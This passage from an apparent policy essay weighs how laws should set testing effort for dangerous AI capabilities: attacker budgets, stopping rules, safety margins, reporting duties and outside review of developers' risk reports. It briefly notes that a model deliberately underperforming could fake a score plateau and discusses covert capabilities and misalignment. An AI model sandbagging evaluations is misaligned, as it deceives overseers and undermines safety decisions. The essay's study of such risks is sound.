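The testing budget can instead depend on how much an attacker could spend. If an attacker can spend B on one target and each attempt costs c, the tester must allow k = B/c attempts. If B is $2,000 and c is $10, k is 200. If c falls to $5, k rises to 400 without any amendment.

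The two figures in the invented clause imply very different budgets for the attacker. Its 10 attempts match an attacker who spends $100, while its 500 GPU-hours match one who spends about $2,250. To justify both, the drafters would have to assume an attacker who spends more than 20 times as much on training a model as on using it. They would probably have noticed this if they had stated the attacker's budget first.

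Testers can't always afford to match an attacker's spending on every task. An attacker with $1 million, close to the figure the EU Code uses in its rules on computer security, could make 100,000 attempts at one target. Testing 100 tasks that thoroughly would cost $100 million. Nobody will spend that much, so testers would have to run fewer attempts and extrapolate, and a developer that wants a low score can choose an extrapolation curve that gives one.

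Prices after release also matter. If the price of an attempt halves every year and the developer offers the model for two years, $2,000 will eventually buy 800 attempts instead of 200. For a task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 55%. The formula should therefore use the lowest price the developer expects while people can still use the model, a period that has no clear end if anyone can download it.

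Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify this kind of matching for misuse by people, though the testers may need access that the attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. When a model causes harm on its own, there is no human attacker to match, so testers would have to get close to the "true limit" of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could currently show that testers had done this.

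### Stopping when more effort adds little

A *stopping rule* requires testers to keep increasing their effort until an increase raises the score by less than a set amount. For example, they might keep doubling the number of attempts until a doubling adds less than two points.

The model from the earlier release decision always solves 20 of 100 tasks, never solves 30, and solves the other 50 on 2% of its attempts. A tester who starts with one attempt stops almost at once, because doubling to two raises the expected score only from 21 to 22. A tester who starts with ten sees gains of 7, 11, 12 and 8 points from the first four doublings. The fifth adds less than two, so the tester stops at 320 attempts with a score of 70. Ten attempts are therefore a reasonable starting point, though too few for the whole test.

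The set amount matters just as much. If the rule allowed the tester to stop when a doubling added less than eight points, the same tester would stop at 20 attempts with a score of 37, and the developer would release the model.

A good stopping rule adapts to the subject. In the token experiments described earlier, models gained little from longer attempts at medical questions but kept improving at hacking puzzles. Testers following a stopping rule would end the medical test early and continue the hacking test, without a regulator having to list a limit for each. They would also have raised their limits for hacking when extra tokens began to help in late 2025.

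The weakness is that scores can level off under one method when another might still raise them. If a developer had tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench only in the worse scaffold, extra attempts might never have closed the gap with the better one, and the developer could have truthfully reported that further effort added nothing. A model that deliberately underperforms could produce the same misleading plateau. Testers can reduce the problem by varying the scaffold, token limit and fine-tuning as well as the number of attempts, and by letting an outside team try to beat their score, but they cannot test methods that nobody has invented yet.

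### A margin for later methods

A *safety margin* partly allows for such methods. If the developer has promised to hold back any model that scores 50 or more, a ten-point margin means holding back any model that scores 40 or more.

Earlier experiments give no clear guide to how large the margin should be. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 6 points and another's by 36. A 6-point margin would have been far too small for the second model, but a 36-point margin would hold back any model that scored 14, including one that could solve 20 easy tasks and could never solve any others.

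A margin also can't make up for a weak test. With ten attempts per task, the example model scores 29, so the developer would release it even after adding ten points.

How long the margin has to last depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retest it every six months and add safeguards if a new method raises the score. Its margin needs to cover only the methods that appear between tests. A company that publishes a model for download can't take it back, so it needs a much larger margin.

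Somebody still has to choose a number for each formula. The attacker's budget seems the best of them, because it describes the danger directly and needs to change only when the likely attackers change. A stopping rule works well alongside it, since it shows whether the testers stopped while the score was still rising.

### Beginning with principles

An open duty, such as the EU's, leaves out even these numbers. It covers a better scaffold as soon as that scaffold becomes part of the state of the art.

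Schuett and colleagues make the fullest case for starting this way, under close oversight, and adding detail later. They think policymakers should choose the level of detail separately for each requirement, so a few requirements could be specific from the start. Their advice rests on seven assumptions they stated in 2024.

| Assumption | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| A. Risks from the most advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly | Yes |
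| B. Many safety practices are still new | Yes for elicitation, less so for record-keeping |
| C. Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Partly |
| D. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest | Yes |
| E. Regulators have limited expertise and access to information | Yes, but less than before |
| F. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules | Unproven |
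| G. Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | Yes for the largest companies |

The first two still look safe. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) finds no agreed way to judge whether developers' safeguards against biological misuse work.

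The evidence on assumption C is mixed. Only developers can freely fine-tune models they keep on their own computers, and few outsiders could have afforded OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss. But some of the most useful findings on token limits and scaffolds came from AISI and Palisade Research, which don't develop these models, so a law shouldn't rely on developers alone to find better methods.

A public argument about Anthropic bears on assumption D. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly precautions the company had taken, such as delaying a model and adding strong biological safeguards. Even if Amodei is right,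 a company that acts against its commercial interest still has that interest, and a law also has to work for companies that wouldn't make the same choice.

Regulators have begun to acquire expertise. According to SecureBio (2026), the Commission's AI Office hired a consortium to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with SecureBio developing the biological tests. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

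Assumption F matters most for elicitation, and the best evidence for it comes from METR, which isn't a regulator. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a report by Anthropic didn't adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models automating research. Six months later, METR reviewed the company's next report with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside experts can therefore judge a developer's case without a detailed rulebook. This doesn't show that the Commission's small evaluation unit can do the same for every advanced model sold in Europe.

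Assumption G may weaken as more companies cross the compute thresholds. Small developers might prefer a checklist because they are less able than firms with billions in revenue to pay lawyers to guess what "state of the art" means.

On balance, the evidence favours an open duty for elicitation methods, as long as somebody oversees it. The EU got the order slightly wrong, because the Code came out a year before the Commission could enforce the underlying duties. Developers therefore had discretion without the close oversight that was supposed to go with it.

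### Where should the rules become specific first?

One of the Code's measures requires companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this measure, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into a detailed checklist. Such a checklist should last because a company doesn't need to reorganise its management when somebody publishes a new scaffold, whereas a checklist of good scaffolds would soon need replacing.

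GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, shows that the lack of detail leaves developers so much discretion that their biological tests use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes the results hard to compare. Developers also focus their tests on models as ordinary customers get them, and are less consistent in covering trusted access programmes, in which a developer makes special arrangements for selected users.

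GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting *uplift*, which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. Schuett also works at GovAI, and the report fits the 2024 advice well, since GovAI asks for more detail after two years of practice have exposed particular gaps. A standard reporting format can outlast many testing methods. It won't make two tests comparable by itself, but it lets readers see how they differ.

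Some of these differences can change a score substantially. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Maria Federica Martino Lena describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. The company made the cautious assumption that the model could do any dangerous task it refused. Suppose a model solves 20 tasks out of 100, refuses 30 and fails the rest. A developer using OpenAI's method would report a score of 50, while one that counted refusals as failures would report 20.

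Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make judgments in testing, including when to stop. Developers would still make each choice themselves but would have to explain it. This seems a sensible way to get comparable information without requiring a fixed method.

### Making developers state their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, mentioned earlier, would go further by making developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Under the invented clause, a developer reports only that it ran ten attempts. Under their proposal, it might have to defend a statement like this:

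> We assume that an attacker with $2,000 could not get this model to solve more than 30 of our 100 hacking tasks.

The developer could support this statement with results from a second scaffold, an outside team's best score and the gain from its last doubling of attempts. It could not do so for the example model, because the score is still rising at ten attempts. Writing the assumption down also makes it easier to see when a result is out of date, because anyone with access to the model can check whether the assumption still holds when a better scaffold appears. A record that the model "passed with ten attempts" does not allow this check, since it stays true whatever scaffolds are developed later.

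It is hard to decide how strict the duty should be. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want development of high-risk systems to stop unless experts judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also say that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so a literal version of the rule might stop the development of advanced AI immediately. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature that didn't want it would have to require less certainty, and developers might then repeat the same reassurances in their reports every year.

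Barnett and Thiergart offer a partial solution. They think tests are worth running even when the assumptions are weak, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a model is safe. A law could follow this by requiring a developer that can't justify its elicitation to apply the safeguards it would need if the model had the dangerous ability. The developer could still release the model, but it couldn't use a poor test to avoid those safeguards.

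Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles such a declaration. It divides its argument about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend) into numbered claims. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one of the limitations it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively light and relied only on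 Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

The review is more about misalignment than elicitation, but it makes elicitation more important. If limited ability is the main reason to think a model is safe, under-elicitation undermines the whole case. The numbered claims made the weak points easier for outsiders to find, but they didn't make the case stronger.

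### How much can published reports show?

The Future of Life Institute's comparison showed that outsiders often have little to examine. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are generally too vague to verify or disprove, so companies first need to publish more evidence. She adds that researchers at competing companies read each other's safety reports to learn how to handle practical problems, but the reports usually leave out the details needed to copy a method.

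Companies have a commercial reason to withhold evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check part of the conclusion without the redacted material.

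A reporting duty should therefore require a full report for the regulator and a public version that lists what the company has removed. The company may have to remove some elicitation methods for safety as well as business reasons. The number of attempts, the token limit and the success rates usually give an attacker much less help, so the public version should normally include them.

### Does an open duty go out of date too?

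People can gradually come to read "state of the art" as a fixed rule, even if the words stay the same for decades. If a regulator accepts 50 attempts from one company, 50 may become the rule for everyone. The Code's example of 20 business days might become a rule in the same way. The exchange of ideas that Cotra describes could spread a weak habit as easily as a good method.

Courts don't have to accept an industry's custom as the standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable after two tugs lost their barges in a storm. The crews had missed the weather warnings because their radios weren't working. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt useful equipment. The EU Code similarly places "state of the art" above the best practice that developers have already accepted.

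But the tug case was easy to prove, since everyone knew that radios existed and could receive weather reports. With elicitation, somebody has to show that a better method was available and would have raised the score. Regulators could also look for signs that companies are following an outdated custom. If every company still reports 50 attempts after the price of an attempt has halved twice, they are probably copying the usual number rather than judging how many attempts they should make.

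The duty can also change too fast for developers to keep up. If somebody publishes a much better scaffold on 1 March and a developer finishes its tests on 5 March, it would be unfair to call those tests unlawful. The law could limit the state of the art to methods that had been public for at least 60 days when testing began. A developer that learned of a better method before release would still have to try it, but could do so on a smaller set of tasks.

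### Fixed minimums and an open duty above them

A combined law would fix the things that testers and regulators need whatever the method, and leave the method open:

> Before releasing a model, a developer must test it for dangerous capabilities using state-of-the-art elicitation, and at least as thoroughly as an attacker could with the budget the regulator has set for that harm. It must give internal and outside testers at least 20 business days and access to a version without safeguards. It must report its methods, the success rate on each task, and how much its last increase in effort added to the score.

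The table sorts the main requirements by whether a legislature can safely fix them.

| Requirement | Safe to fix? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of methods and results | Yes | Readers need this information whichever method the tester used |
| Access for outside testers | Yes | Better methods still need access to the model |
| Minimum time for testers | Yes | The open duty still requires more time when a test needs it |
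| Named scaffold | No | A scaffold that suits one model may fail with the next |
| Attempts per task | No, except as a starting point | The right number depends on prices and on the attacker |
| Token limit | No | New models can use more, and subjects differ widely |
| Fine-tuning budget | No | GPU-hours are a poor guide to how much ability the training brings out |

Access is worth fixing in law because companies can otherwise change their minds. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, then committed a few days later to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but neither the public nor the regulator had any say in them.

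The 20-business-day figure is somewhat arbitrary. If AI agents take over most of the testing, 20 days may come to seem long, and the legislature could let outside testers agree to finish early. But the figure is less dangerous than a required number of attempts, because few people would mistake 20 days of work for evidence that a model can't do something.

Under this law, the developer in the running example couldn't stop at ten attempts. If the regulator had set the attacker's budget at $2,000, the developer's testing would have to be as thorough as 200 attempts, and it would then hold the model back. Even if it stopped at ten, it would have to report that going from five attempts to ten had added four points, so any reader could see that the testing had ended too soon.

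The regulator would still have to keep the attacker's budget up to date and check that developers had described their testing honestly, but it would not have to issue a new rule each time somebody published a better scaffold.
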